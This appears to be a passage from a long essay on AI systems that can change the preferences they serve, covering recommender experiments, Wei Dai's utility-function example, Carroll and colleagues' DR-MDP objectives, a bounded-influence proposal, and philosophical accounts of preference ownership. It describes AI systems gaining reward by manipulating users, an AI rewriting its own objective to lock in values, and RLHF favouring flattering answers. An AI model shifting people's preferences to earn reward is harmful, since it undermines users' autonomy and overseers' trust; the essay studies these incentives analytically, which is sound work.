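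Recommendations can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and distances herself from her family, but the platform was responding to her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain what they mean by "users like you" and to let people say what they would like to see. But many users ignore the controls they already have. Better controls would also have a drawback, since House might never have asked for the playlist that set her thinking.

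### Preferences changed or merely served

Suppose a video platform's records show that one in ten of the videos a woman watched a year ago was about cooking, and now six in ten are. She may have come to like cooking more, or she may always have liked it and the platform may have taken a year to detect it. The platform could check how often she watches a cooking video when shown one, but that rate would also rise if the platform had got better at picking the cooking videos she likes.

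The platform would learn more by showing her a few randomly chosen cooking videos each month. If she watches more of them than she did a year ago, her taste may have changed, or she may have moved to a flat with a decent kitchen. To rule out causes like the kitchen, the platform would need to show the same videos to similar users whose feeds it had left alone.

In a randomized experiment, the algorithm on X caused people to follow more conservative accounts. But a Republican who follows an activist he discovered there may have acquired a new taste, or he may have found someone he would have followed years ago had he known about him. The shift in opinions came mostly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. This pattern fits equally well with the algorithm serving sympathies they already had and with it persuading them, because people who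 half agree are easier to convince.

The same doubt applies to House. Researchers could withhold such recommendations from some users at random and later ask everyone about their sexuality. If more of those who saw the recommendations called themselves bisexual, the recommendations would have affected their answers, but perhaps by helping them notice an attraction they already felt.

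## Formal models of a system that can change the preferences it serves

A platform's records may not show whether it changed its users' tastes, but one can still work out whether changing them would have raised its score. Wei Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, did this for an AI that maximises satisfied preferences. Dai started from a 2007 post on a utilitarian forum by DanielLC, who, like Zinke, had raised the problem that it may be easier to change people's preferences than the world.

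### Wei Dai's three utility functions

A utility function gives a score to each possible history of the world, *w*. Wei Dai considers three:

- *U*(*w*) adds up how well *w* satisfies the preferences of everyone who exists at any time in *w*.
- *U*′(*w*) counts only the people who exist when the AI makes its decision.
- *U*″(*w*) counts only the people who existed at one fixed moment, *T*₀.

An AI that maximises *U* might kill everyone alive and create people who are easier to satisfy, if there were enough of them to outweigh the victims in the sum. Or it might persuade existing people to be happier with things as they are. A commenter, Hal Finney, thought this wouldn't be a disaster because persuasion probably has strong limits. Wei Dai replied that the AI would modify people physically instead.

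*U*′ avoids the problem as long as the AI uses the preferences people have when it decides, because new people and new preferences then add nothing to the score. But the AI makes many decisions, and different people are alive for each. Suppose that everyone alive today wants a valley to stay forested forever, and everyone alive in a hundred years will want houses there. Today's *U*′ favours keeping the trees, but in a hundred years the same AI would cut them down. The AI can predict this now and prevent it by replacing *U*′ with *U*″, with *T*₀ set to today. Doing so gives a better result by today's *U*′, so the AI makes the change at once.

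The AI then has no reason to rewrite itself again, but it will always serve the preferences of whoever was alive on its first day. Wei Dai doubts that a utilitarian would want this. Another commenter, wedrifid, accepts this outcome and points out that many people alive now care about future generations. But their concern protects future people only in the ways that present people care about. A woman who mainly wants her great-grandchildren to keep her religion, for example, gives them less protection than one who wants them to be happy.

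Mitchell Porter objected that *U*′ and *U*″ are different functions, so only a badly programmed AI would swap one for the other. He has a point, because the AI's "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function changes over time. An AI that scored each moment by the preferences of the people alive then would have no reason to fix today's preferences for ever. But DanielLC's problem would return, because the AI would score higher whenever the people alive later were easier to satisfy.

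Wei Dai wondered whether an AI could count everybody, including past people and people who might never exist, as Robin Hanson's approach to moral philosophy tries to do. But if it gave every logically possible utility function equal weight, each would cancel its opposite, so somebody would have to choose the weights.

One commenter thought changes within a single life were a far worse problem than changes between generations. A friend of hers had once been addicted to heroin. He knew he was failing out of school and wasting away, but he didn't care as long as he had the drug. An AI serving him would have to choose between what he wanted then and what he wanted at other times, even if nobody was ever born or died.

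### A decision model with changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine this second kind of change. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that makes a series of decisions. An MDP is written ⟨*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*⟩, where *S* is the set of states the world can be in, *A* is the set of actions, *T* gives the probability of each next state after an action, and *R* is a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon, *H*.

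An ordinary MDP has one reward function, which never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP:

⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*θ⟩

Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in, and θ is one of them. *T* now gives the joint probability of the next states of the world and the person, so the system's actions can change both. *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score the person in state θ would give to a step in which action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s*′. A person in one state can score steps that happen while they are in another, as a sober man can score what he does when drunk.

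Θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning from people's feedback rarely separate them. A change in θ may therefore be only a change of belief.

Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is the best one by every *R*θ that the person could come to have. In symbols, there is no policy π such that, for every θ in Θ,

π maximises E[ Σ *R*θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) ],

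where the sum runs over all the steps. If the sober man and the drunk man would both choose the same policy, there is no ambiguity, however much their scores differ.

The model also needs a way to tell influence from change that would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, π₀, under which the system always does nothing. Let ξ be the sequence of cognitive states that the person passes through. A policy influences the person if

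P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π₀).

Suppose a man would have grown fonder of jazz with age. By this definition, a system influences him if it keeps his taste exactly as it was, but not if it lets his taste develop on its own. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person, even if the influence is only a side effect of something else the system does.

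### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state or leaves him there. The table gives his score for each action.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
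| Bob's preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The two scores for showing the theories come from Carroll and colleagues' discussion of Bob, and the scores for doing nothing come from another of their examples, which they describe as mathematically identical.

Suppose the system maximises *real-time reward*, meaning that Bob scores each step with the preferences he has at that step:

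*R*θ₀(*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁) + *R*θ₁(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂) + … for *H* steps.

The original Bob scores the first conspiracy theory he is shown at −100. By the next step he is a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later one at 100. A system that always shows him conspiracy theories therefore earns 100*H* − 200 over *H* steps, compared with 10*H* for doing nothing.

| Horizon, in steps | Always show them | Do nothing |
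| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Changing Bob's preferences gives a higher total reward than leaving them alone from the third step onwards. One appendix of the paper lists influencing him as optimal at every horizon, but that conflicts with both the main text and these sums.

Over three steps, the original Bob would score the conspiracy policy at −300 and inaction at 30. Bob the conspiracy theorist would score them at 300 and −300, so the case is normatively ambiguous. Real-time reward resolves it in the conspiracy theorist's favour because it lets the original Bob score only the first step, even though he objects to all three.

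If Bob really hated the prospect of becoming a conspiracy theorist, his first score arguably should have been much lower than −100. It could even fall as the horizon lengthens, so that changing him would never be worthwhile. But the conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his own scores, and the original Bob could lower his again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and see no reason to expect it to end.

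### When changing a person pays

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. It covers cases with finitely many states and no chance, in which the person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. Call the original cognitive state θ₀ and the altered one θ₁. Let *s*₀ be the starting state of the world and *s*₁ its state just after the change. Define the long-run average reward of a policy as

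*r̄*(π, *s*, θ) = the limit, as *h* grows, of (total real-time reward over *h* steps) / *h*,

starting from *s* and θ. The theorem then says that if some policy π satisfies

*r̄*(π, *s*₁, θ₁) − max *r̄*(π′, *s*₀, θ₀) > ε,

where ε is a positive number and the maximum is over every policy π′ that never causes the change, then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence at any sufficiently long horizon.

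Suppose the system can get more reward per step from the altered person than it ever could from the unaltered one. If it has enough time, every best policy alters the person, because the recurring gain eventually exceeds the one-time loss from making the change. If the change loses 1,000 units of reward in total and then adds 0.1 per step, the system recovers the loss after 10,000 steps.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he can go back to his original preferences, but the sums above give the same result for him. Denisbider's machine fits the theorem better, because its changes are permanent and no unaltered person would score as high as one in endless bliss.

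Shortening a system's planning horizon can prevent some attempts to change people's preferences, but it also makes the system ignore delayed harm. A system that looks one step ahead can't plan a change that takes ten, and it has no reason to accept less reward at first for more after someone has changed. Clickbait gets more clicks today and leaves users disillusioned later, so a system scored only on the next click will choose it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. Longer horizons, however, might allow a system to discover how to make people addicted. In one constructed example, the system gains from influencing someone only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another, it gains at every odd horizon and no even one.

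It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, by how long it predicted the user would keep watching in the whole session. The company trained these predictions on sessions that earlier versions of the system had shaped, so they reflected what the system would recommend later. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this cycle of training and recommending leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session, if the predictions are accurate enough. Real predictions probably aren't, and users' circumstances keep changing, so nobody knows how closely platforms approach that policy.

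### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

If no horizon is safe, one can change the objective instead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight, and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Which preferences score the steps | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | It pays to make the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end, for every step | Earlier objections count for nothing, so changing Bob pays even at a horizon of one |
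| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start, for every step | It can lock preferences in, or lead the person into a state they come to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still produce harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Inaction is often the only policy left |
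| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, for the next step only | It can still favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked out as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as good as inaction | If they disagree enough, only inaction qualifies |

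Besides the fault in Bob's case, real-time reward can favour a change that the person would reject both before and after it. Suppose the original person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the altered person scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction. Yet over three steps inaction totals 15, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the altered person gives everything a higher score. Defending this result on the grounds that the altered person is better off assumes that the two sets of scores are on a common scale, as the sums about Ann's apple and banana did.

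Final reward resembles a common way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers after reading them. An answer that flatters the reader or hides its mistakes may win the comparison. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) considers deliberately influencing these people so that the preferences they report fit the preference model assumed in training. That could make the training work better, but it also shows how easily training a chatbot can come to include adjusting the people who give the feedback.

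Unlike the wirehead machine, a system using initial reward, which resembles Wei Dai's *U*″, would leave the original Bob alone. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and if he recovered, it would turn him back. Learning his preferences again every month wouldn't necessarily help, because each month he would ask for more of the same.

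Maximizing initial reward can also change a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's case of a man who longs to be a poet but would hate being one, and add a rather implausible case about water. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The system makes him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three, so he drinks the two he originally wanted. By his original preferences, his score rises from −1 to 0. By his new ones, it is −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target.

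ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, first rules out every policy that any reachable version of the person would rate below inaction. It then rules out any remaining policy if another one is better for some version and worse for none. This works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The would-be cook and the would-be teacher disagree about which is better, but both think staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. Bob's two versions disagree too much, so the system must do nothing.

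ParetoUD isn't perfectly safe either, since Carroll and colleagues note that it permits making Charlie aim for three. Every version of Charlie presumably thinks that drinking two units is better than drinking one. None of them can score becoming more anxious, because a reward function in this model can't directly evaluate a move from one reward function to another. Because of this limit, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, the model can't directly express the meta-preference most relevant to the wirehead scenario, the wish that nobody rewrite one's preferences.

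### Two cases with the same mathematics

Diana's example includes the scores missing from Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can either do nothing or nudge her to exercise, which energises her. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores it at 100 and wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired.

Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, and the system's actions have the same effects. Yet many people would side with the original Bob, who wants no conspiracy theories, and with the energised Diana, who wants the nudge. Any objective that uses only the parts of the DR-MDP must give the same answer in both cases, so either at least one of these verdicts is wrong or the objective must use information outside the DR-MDP.

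One way to avoid the problem is to side with tired Diana. She may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone, and nudging her anyway is paternalistic. The verdicts on the two cases then agree. But the same problem would come up for anyone who thinks some changes against a person's prior wishes are good and others bad, as most people do about education and addiction.

Another response is that the model omits whatever makes the cases different, perhaps that the system deceived Bob and only encouraged Diana. Carroll and colleagues grant that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant facts in practice, let alone turn them into rewards. That is a reasonable doubt about building such systems, but it doesn't show that the difference between Bob and Diana can't be explained. The explanation has to come from how their preferences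 arose or what they would think of those preferences on reflection, rather than from how strongly they hold them.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that once someone has chosen an objective, any DR-MDP can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP with a single fixed reward function. An engineer must therefore decide whose preferences count before reducing the problem to a standard one.

### Simulated users

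An incentive is a property of the best policy, which a system in training may never find. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues studied recommender systems with simulated users. They inferred each simulated user's cognitive state, and how such states change, from users' past behaviour, but assumed they already knew how a user's state determined the rewards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) credits that work with formalising the problem that recommenders gain an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

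Researchers who simulate users write the rules by which the users' preferences change. A simulation can show that a system would exploit those rules, but not that real people follow them. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether the recommenders in use discover harmful long-term ways to influence people. The later experiment on X showed that switching on a feed algorithm can shift opinions, but it wasn't designed to test whether the algorithm had been rewarded in training for shifting them.

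Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player make soup. The player likes some tasks more than others, and doing a task makes them like it more. Suppose the player at first likes only delivering finished soups. Each soup needs three onions, so a player who loved handling onions would have more to enjoy than one who loved only deliveries. A robot that maximises real-time reward could block the way to the plates until the player gave up and started on the onions, without having to persuade them of anything. A robot that maximises initial reward could instead block the onions, even when using one would raise the team's score, in case the player came to like handling them.

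### A cap on influence, and who sets the baseline

None of the eight objectives limits how much a system influences a person, except by forbidding influence or requiring every version of the person to accept it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limiting the amount directly. They think AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and they criticise ParetoUD because a system following it would often do nothing. Their model also represents a person's beliefs and preferences separately, so it could in principle distinguish misinforming Bob from changing what he cares about.

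They call their limit *bounded influence*. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy, which need not be inaction. At each step *t*, one measures the distance *d* between the preferences that the person is expected to have under each:

Δ(*t*) = *d*( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] ).

The system must then keep within two limits:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step.

*B* is a total budget for influence, and δ is meant to limit how fast preferences change. Suppose a woman's taste for long articles, on a scale from 0 to 1, would stay at 0.50 under the baseline. With a new feed, it is 0.48 in the first week and 0.45 in every week after that, so the gap from the baseline is 0.02 in the first week and 0.05 in each later week. If *B* is 0.20 and δ is 0.10, the feed stays within both limits for four weeks, when the gaps total 0.17. In the fifth week the total reaches 0.22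 and exceeds *B*, although her taste hasn't changed since the second week.

A small change that lasts eventually uses up any budget, even if she is glad of it. The other limit is also flawed. It is meant to limit speed, but Δ(*t*) is the whole gap between her taste and the baseline at that time, so the feed could move her by the full 0.10 in a single week. Limiting speed would require comparing each week's gap with the previous week's. Both faults look fixable, and Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch.

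The cap matters because the other constraints wouldn't stop denisbider's machine by themselves. One of them requires that the person be content with how things went, judging by the preferences they have at the end, and the machine could easily satisfy that. If the baseline were inaction and the budget were small, the cap would keep the machine from changing anyone's preferences very much. If the baseline were a second machine that also wireheaded everyone, the gap would be zero and the cap would permit everything.

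Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline, *B*, δ and the measure of distance. They suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also admit that comparing a system with no intervention works badly where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. A cap on influence would then help preserve those harmful preferences. It can also take a decision to define "no intervention". In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing users ordinary news as inaction because a feed based on upvotes would show it by default, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

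If a company chose the baseline for its own product, it could use the previous version. Each year's feed would only have to stay close to the previous year's, so after ten years users' preferences could have changed a great deal without the company ever exceeding the cap. A regulator could insist on a fixed baseline, but it would then be deciding how the preferences of millions of people ought to develop. Users could choose for themselves, but they would have to do so before the system had much effect on them, because after a month of conspiracy theories Bob would choose a feed full of them.

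## Two tests of ownership, endorsement now and how the preference arose

Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he would sincerely choose his feed and defend the choice to anyone who questioned it. Some philosophers would say that his preference is his own because he endorses it when he thinks about it. Others would also ask how he came to have it, and point to the system that gave it to him.

### Frankfurt's three addicts

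The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known version of the endorsement test in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). He first distinguishes a first-order desire, such as a craving for a cigarette, from a second-order desire about it. He calls it a second-order volition when a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

Pomona College's notes on Frankfurt's essay explain the difference between a second-order desire and a second-order volition with his example of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and he doesn't want the craving to move him to take it. He therefore has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

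Frankfurt then imagines three people addicted to the same drug. The unwilling addict wants his desire to stay clean to win out over his craving, but it never does. Frankfurt thinks this man can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever was necessary to get it back if he ever lost it. The third addict may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which wins. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, his word for any creature without second-order volitions, including small children and all non-human animals.

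By this test the craving belongs to the willing addict but not to the unwilling one. Frankfurt accepts that the willing addict's will is not free, since he would crave the drug whatever he thought of the craving. But he still takes the drug "of his own free will", because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. A preference can therefore be someone's own even if they could never have got rid of it.

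The test gives plausible results for some of the patients who received brain stimulation. The woman who begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator was much like the unwilling addict, while Mr. B. was happy to be a man who loved Johnny Cash.

### The regress, and wholeheartedness

A smoker craves a cigarette and wishes she didn't. Frankfurt uses the wish to decide that the craving isn't her own, but the wish is a desire too, and she may have it only because her mother nagged her for years. If a desire needs endorsement from a higher one before it counts as hers, her wish needs endorsement from a third-order desire, which needs a fourth, and so on. If her wish needs no endorsement, it is unclear why her craving does. Gary Watson made this objection in 1975. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) adds that manipulation or oppression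 can taint a person's reflective judgments as badly as their ordinary desires.

*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) traces the several replies Frankfurt tried. In 1971 he said that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one of their desires. Watson called this arbitrary. Piper sharpened the objection, arguing that nobody can settle whether any questions remain just by deciding that none do, and that lacking the stamina to keep asking doesn't give the last desire any authority.

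In a later essay, Frankfurt compared the decision to endorse a desire to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures could go on checking it forever, but she can sensibly stop if her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. Likewise, a person who finds no conflict among their desires, and expects none, can stop asking whether they endorse them.

By 1992 he no longer relied on a decision. A person is wholehearted about a desire if they are satisfied with it, and satisfaction is just the absence of any tendency to change one's condition. This does end the regress, because the absence of such a tendency doesn't need a further desire to endorse it.

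But finding no conflict is reassuring only if the check could have revealed one. A woman who checks her sum on a calculator that somebody has tampered with will get the same wrong answer every time. A person whose doubts a machine has deleted is in much the same position when they look for a reason to object to what they want.

The endorsement test can also be too strict. Frankfurt describes a man who wants to congratulate an acquaintance and notices a spiteful urge to injure him. Once the man sides with the kinder desire, Frankfurt treats the spite as external to him. Peeters reasonably asks whose spite it is, if not the man's. In *Reasons and Passions*, Scanlon (2002) describes a husband who firmly believes that his wife's feelings matter, but they never occur to him when he makes plans, so he has trained himself to stop and consider them. She might appreciate the effort and still regret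 that he needs to make it. His thoughtlessness seems to be part of him even though he rejects it.

Scanlon suspects that philosophers who ask whether an attitude belongs to someone are asking two questions at once, whether we can judge the person for it and whether it is part of who the person is. He also describes a much broader sense in which everything in a person's mental life is theirs, including itches, pains and any desires that neuroscientists produce by stimulating the brain. A wirehead's desire for the wire is clearly the wirehead's own in this broad sense. The disagreement is about whether it is also theirs in the narrower sense in which an unwilling addict's craving is not his own.

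### A wirehead who approves of the wire

Under Frankfurt's test, the status of wireheads depends on how much the machine changes. If it only added a craving for the wire, they would be unwilling addicts. If it also deleted their meta-preferences, they would be wantons. To leave them content by their own standards, it has to make them want the wire and want that desire to govern what they do.

A person whose meta-preferences the machine has rewritten in this way passes the test. Such a person is a willing and wholehearted addict, since nothing in them resists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates competency conditions for autonomy, such as rational thought and self-control, from authenticity conditions. Someone in permanent, maximal bliss might be unable to reflect on anything, and would then fail the competency conditions. But this objection would not apply if the machine left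 people able to reason, as it presumably could.

Frankfurt was willing to accept results like this one. He wrote in 2002 that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" as far as responsibility for acting on it is concerned (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). He adds that the person's desires and attitudes must be fairly well integrated with the rest of their mind, or they are not genuinely theirs.

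That requirement makes things worse, because the more of a person the machine destroys, the stronger his claim to the desire it gives him. Suppose the machine makes a father want the wire above everything but leaves his love for his daughter as it was. He will probably be torn, and Frankfurt could deny that the new desire is really his. If the machine then removes the love as well, nothing in him resists the desire for the wire, and on Frankfurt's account it becomes fully his own.

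A defender of Frankfurt can fairly reply that the later preference belongs to the wirehead even if the machine's intervention terribly wronged the earlier person. Every preference also has causes outside the person's control, so anyone who thinks the machine's involvement disqualifies a preference must explain why genes, parents and luck do not.

### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's explanation starts from a story in his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher. Beth is just as talented but enjoys other things more, and does no more teaching, research and committee work than she has to. Their dean wants Beth to work harder, so he has psychologists find out what drives Ann and has neuroscientists secretly implant Ann's hierarchy of values in Beth and erase the values that would compete with it. Beth now loves her work. When she thinks critically about her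 new way of life, she approves of it as fully as Ann does of hers.

Ann and Beth give the same answers to every question about what they endorse, so Frankfurt must treat them alike. Mele thinks Ann's devotion is autonomous and Beth's isn't. If he is right, autonomy must depend on something besides a person's present state of mind, and the only relevant difference between the two women is how they came to have their values.

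In later work Mele mainly discusses moral responsibility, which is not quite the same as owning a preference, although the arguments overlap. He imagines an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become kind. Overnight, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. It is hard to blame her. Mele accounts for cases like hers with a condition under which a person is not responsible for an action. It has four parts:

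1. For years, until the manipulators intervened, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. The person was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which the person did not consent and for which they are not responsible, suddenly and radically changed their values and made the action attractive.
4. As a result, the person either cannot bring themselves to do otherwise, or could do so only because of other implanted values that are radically unlike the erased ones.

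Someone who built a life around difficult work, felt only horror at the wire and then woke up wanting it would meet all four parts of Mele's condition. But many people who turn the wire down probably feel some pull towards it. A man who refused it but daydreamed about it on bad days had values that allowed the desire, so the first part doesn't hold for him. The condition therefore covers fewer of the machine's victims than one might expect. The man may still not be responsible for staying on the wire, because Mele claims only that people who meet the whole condition are not responsible, and leaves open whether others are.

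Mele also allows that a person can be responsible for an action despite having had an attitude implanted. He describes Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief while he sleeps. The next day he spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit. Few people would deny him that credit because of the surgery. He would have helped without it, whereas Beth would not have worked so hard and the kind woman would not have killed anyone without the changes made to them.

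### When the person asked for it

If Beth had asked the neuroscientists to give her Ann's values, the operation and its result would have been the same, but most people would probably say that her new devotion was her own. Mele's condition wouldn't apply, because it requires that the person did not consent.

Consent covers only what a person knew they were agreeing to. If Beth asked to be more enthusiastic about her research and the change also made her lose all interest in her friends, she didn't consent to that loss. Mr. B. agreed to electrodes for his obsessive-compulsive disorder, but nobody had told him they might give him a taste for Johnny Cash's music. It hardly matters that he never agreed to this, because the new taste was harmless and didn't conflict with his old values, but it would matter a great deal if the treatment had made him indifferent to his family.

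A careful manipulator can also produce the consent, by making an objector want the wire before asking his permission. The machine would then have induced the preference behind his consent, so anyone who cares about history must ask where that preference came from, and then where the attitudes behind it came from. Unlike Frankfurt's regress through ever higher orders of desire, this one goes back through the person's life and ends in a childhood that nobody consented to.

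### Upbringing

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the fact that we all get our values from influences we didn't choose, so a theory that disqualified every preference shaped by outside influence would leave nobody with a preference of their own. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* draws the same conclusion and proposes a weaker requirement, that people must be able to assess their values critically even if they aren't the ultimate source of them.

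John Christman's proposal concerns the person's attitude to how a preference formed. Mele (1993) quotes a version in *History and Personal Autonomy* on which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire only if they did not resist its development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Christman later used a condition that Quante (2012) calls "non-alienation" in *Autonomous by default*. On this version, a preference is the person's own if they would not feel alienated from it on learning how it formed.

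The two versions can give different results. Consider a woman whose parents brought her up in their religion. At eight she screamed every Sunday when they took her to services. At thirty she knows exactly how she came to believe, and she is glad of it. On the earlier version her faith seems not to be her own, because she resisted its development. That result is harsh, since it would also apply to anyone who fought with a parent about piano practice and now loves to play. On the later version her faith is her own, because she isn't alienated from it.

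The two versions disagree in the same way about the wirehead, but here the earlier one is more plausible. Someone who objects to wireheading resists the machine, or would have resisted if he had known what it was doing, so under the earlier version his preference for the wire is not his own. But once the machine has changed his attitude to having his preferences rewritten, he can study a full record of the procedure without feeling alienated, so the later version on its own would count the preference as his.

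Christman doesn't have to accept that result, because he also limits which reflection counts. In *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2025), he treats influences that effectively prevent reflection as a special case. A machine that stopped people from thinking about what it had done would fall under this restriction. The lucid wirehead is harder to exclude, because he reflects well, using values the machine supplied. The woman of thirty also reflects using values her parents supplied. To count her preferences as her own but not his, Christman needs to explain why the machine distorted his judgment while her parents only formed hers.

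One difference is that her parents couldn't determine what she would end up believing. A child questions what she hears, meets other people and learns from the consequences of her actions, and many children of religious parents grow up to be atheists. An upbringing can also teach a person how to criticise it. If her parents had kept her from every other view and punished each question, her faith would be harder to call her own, and the contrast with the machine would be smaller.

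Critics of free will use the difficulty of drawing this line in their argument. As De Marco explains, they argue that if prior causes determine everything we do, a person whose values come from secret brain surgery is not relevantly different from a typical person. They conclude that since the surgeon's victim isn't responsible, nobody else is either. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either hold the victim responsible, as Frankfurt might, or find a relevant difference, as Mele tries to.

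Small children are a test case for the attempt. In one example, Mickey is a kind little boy about to do the first thing for which he could be morally responsible. Manipulators replace his values overnight with those of a little rascal, and in the morning he gleefully does something unkind. The philosopher Michael McKenna thinks the manipulation makes no difference for a child this young. It is "just dumb luck" which values a child starts out with, and the manipulators only changed which ones Mickey happened to get.

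Mele disagrees, although his four-part condition doesn't cover Mickey, who has no long-standing values for which he was responsible. He points out that Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his actions and adjusted his behaviour, so he had a modest part in making himself kind. The new values were also very different from the old ones, and without them he very probably would not have been unkind. These seem good reasons not to blame Mickey, and they suggest that it partly matters how much of a person a change removes. This is a matter of degree, which a list of four conditions tends to obscure.

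Reflection on one's own history has practical limits too. Christman's *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* considers the problem that requiring such reflection seems to demand more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. People have fluently defended survey answers they never gave, so someone who says she isn't alienated from how she came to believe something may be wrong about how it happened. Even a person who knows the history may have mixed feelings about it. Christman has mentioned that he might love being able to play the piano and hate the methods by which he learned, so it isn't obvious that hating the process should stop the preference from counting as one's own.

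### People with no history

Mele imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and who can shed any of these attitudes. He thinks that, other things being equal, her values can be her own from the first moment. If he is right, owning a preference doesn't require the right kind of past.

Athena may be impossible, because the philosopher Donald Davidson held that thoughts need the right kind of causal history, and on his view a being who appeared from nowhere would at first have no thoughts. Mele therefore adds a case with a causal history less open to this objection. Scientists grow cloned human bodies and keep them unconscious for years. They then give each body a copy of a real person's psychology, including apparent memories. The resulting "minuteling" wakes up facing an important moral decision and lives for no more than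 a minute. Mele says he doesn't know whether the minuteling is responsible for what he decides.

His solution is a negative requirement. To be responsible, people must lack the kind of history that the manipulated killer has, but they need not have any particular kind of history. Athena and the minutelings meet this requirement because nobody erased their values. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza require more. They think people must come to see themselves as agents whom others can fairly praise or blame, and must base that view appropriately on evidence. If this means learning from their own past actions, no instant agent could be responsible for its first act. Mele thinks Fischer and Ravizza need to explain why the same view of oneself wouldn't serve the same purpose if an agent had it from the start.

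Instant agents also show a limit to what a negative condition can protect. The AI in Wei Dai's example could score well by replacing people with others who were easier to satisfy. A new being who wanted bliss from its first moment would have no earlier preference for the AI to overwrite, so Mele's condition would give no reason to doubt that its wish for bliss was its own. The objection to replacing people would have to be about killing the old ones, or about whether the new lives are worth creating. Athena still has an advantage over a creature built to want the wire forever, because she can drop any value she comes to dislike.

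### Which ways of changing people are legitimate

All these theories depend at some point on a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable influences. Nora Ammann tries to draw it directly in *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of posts about AI. She calls a change of values legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new values are better. She takes the word from political philosophy, where a fair election can be legitimate even if the worse candidate wins.

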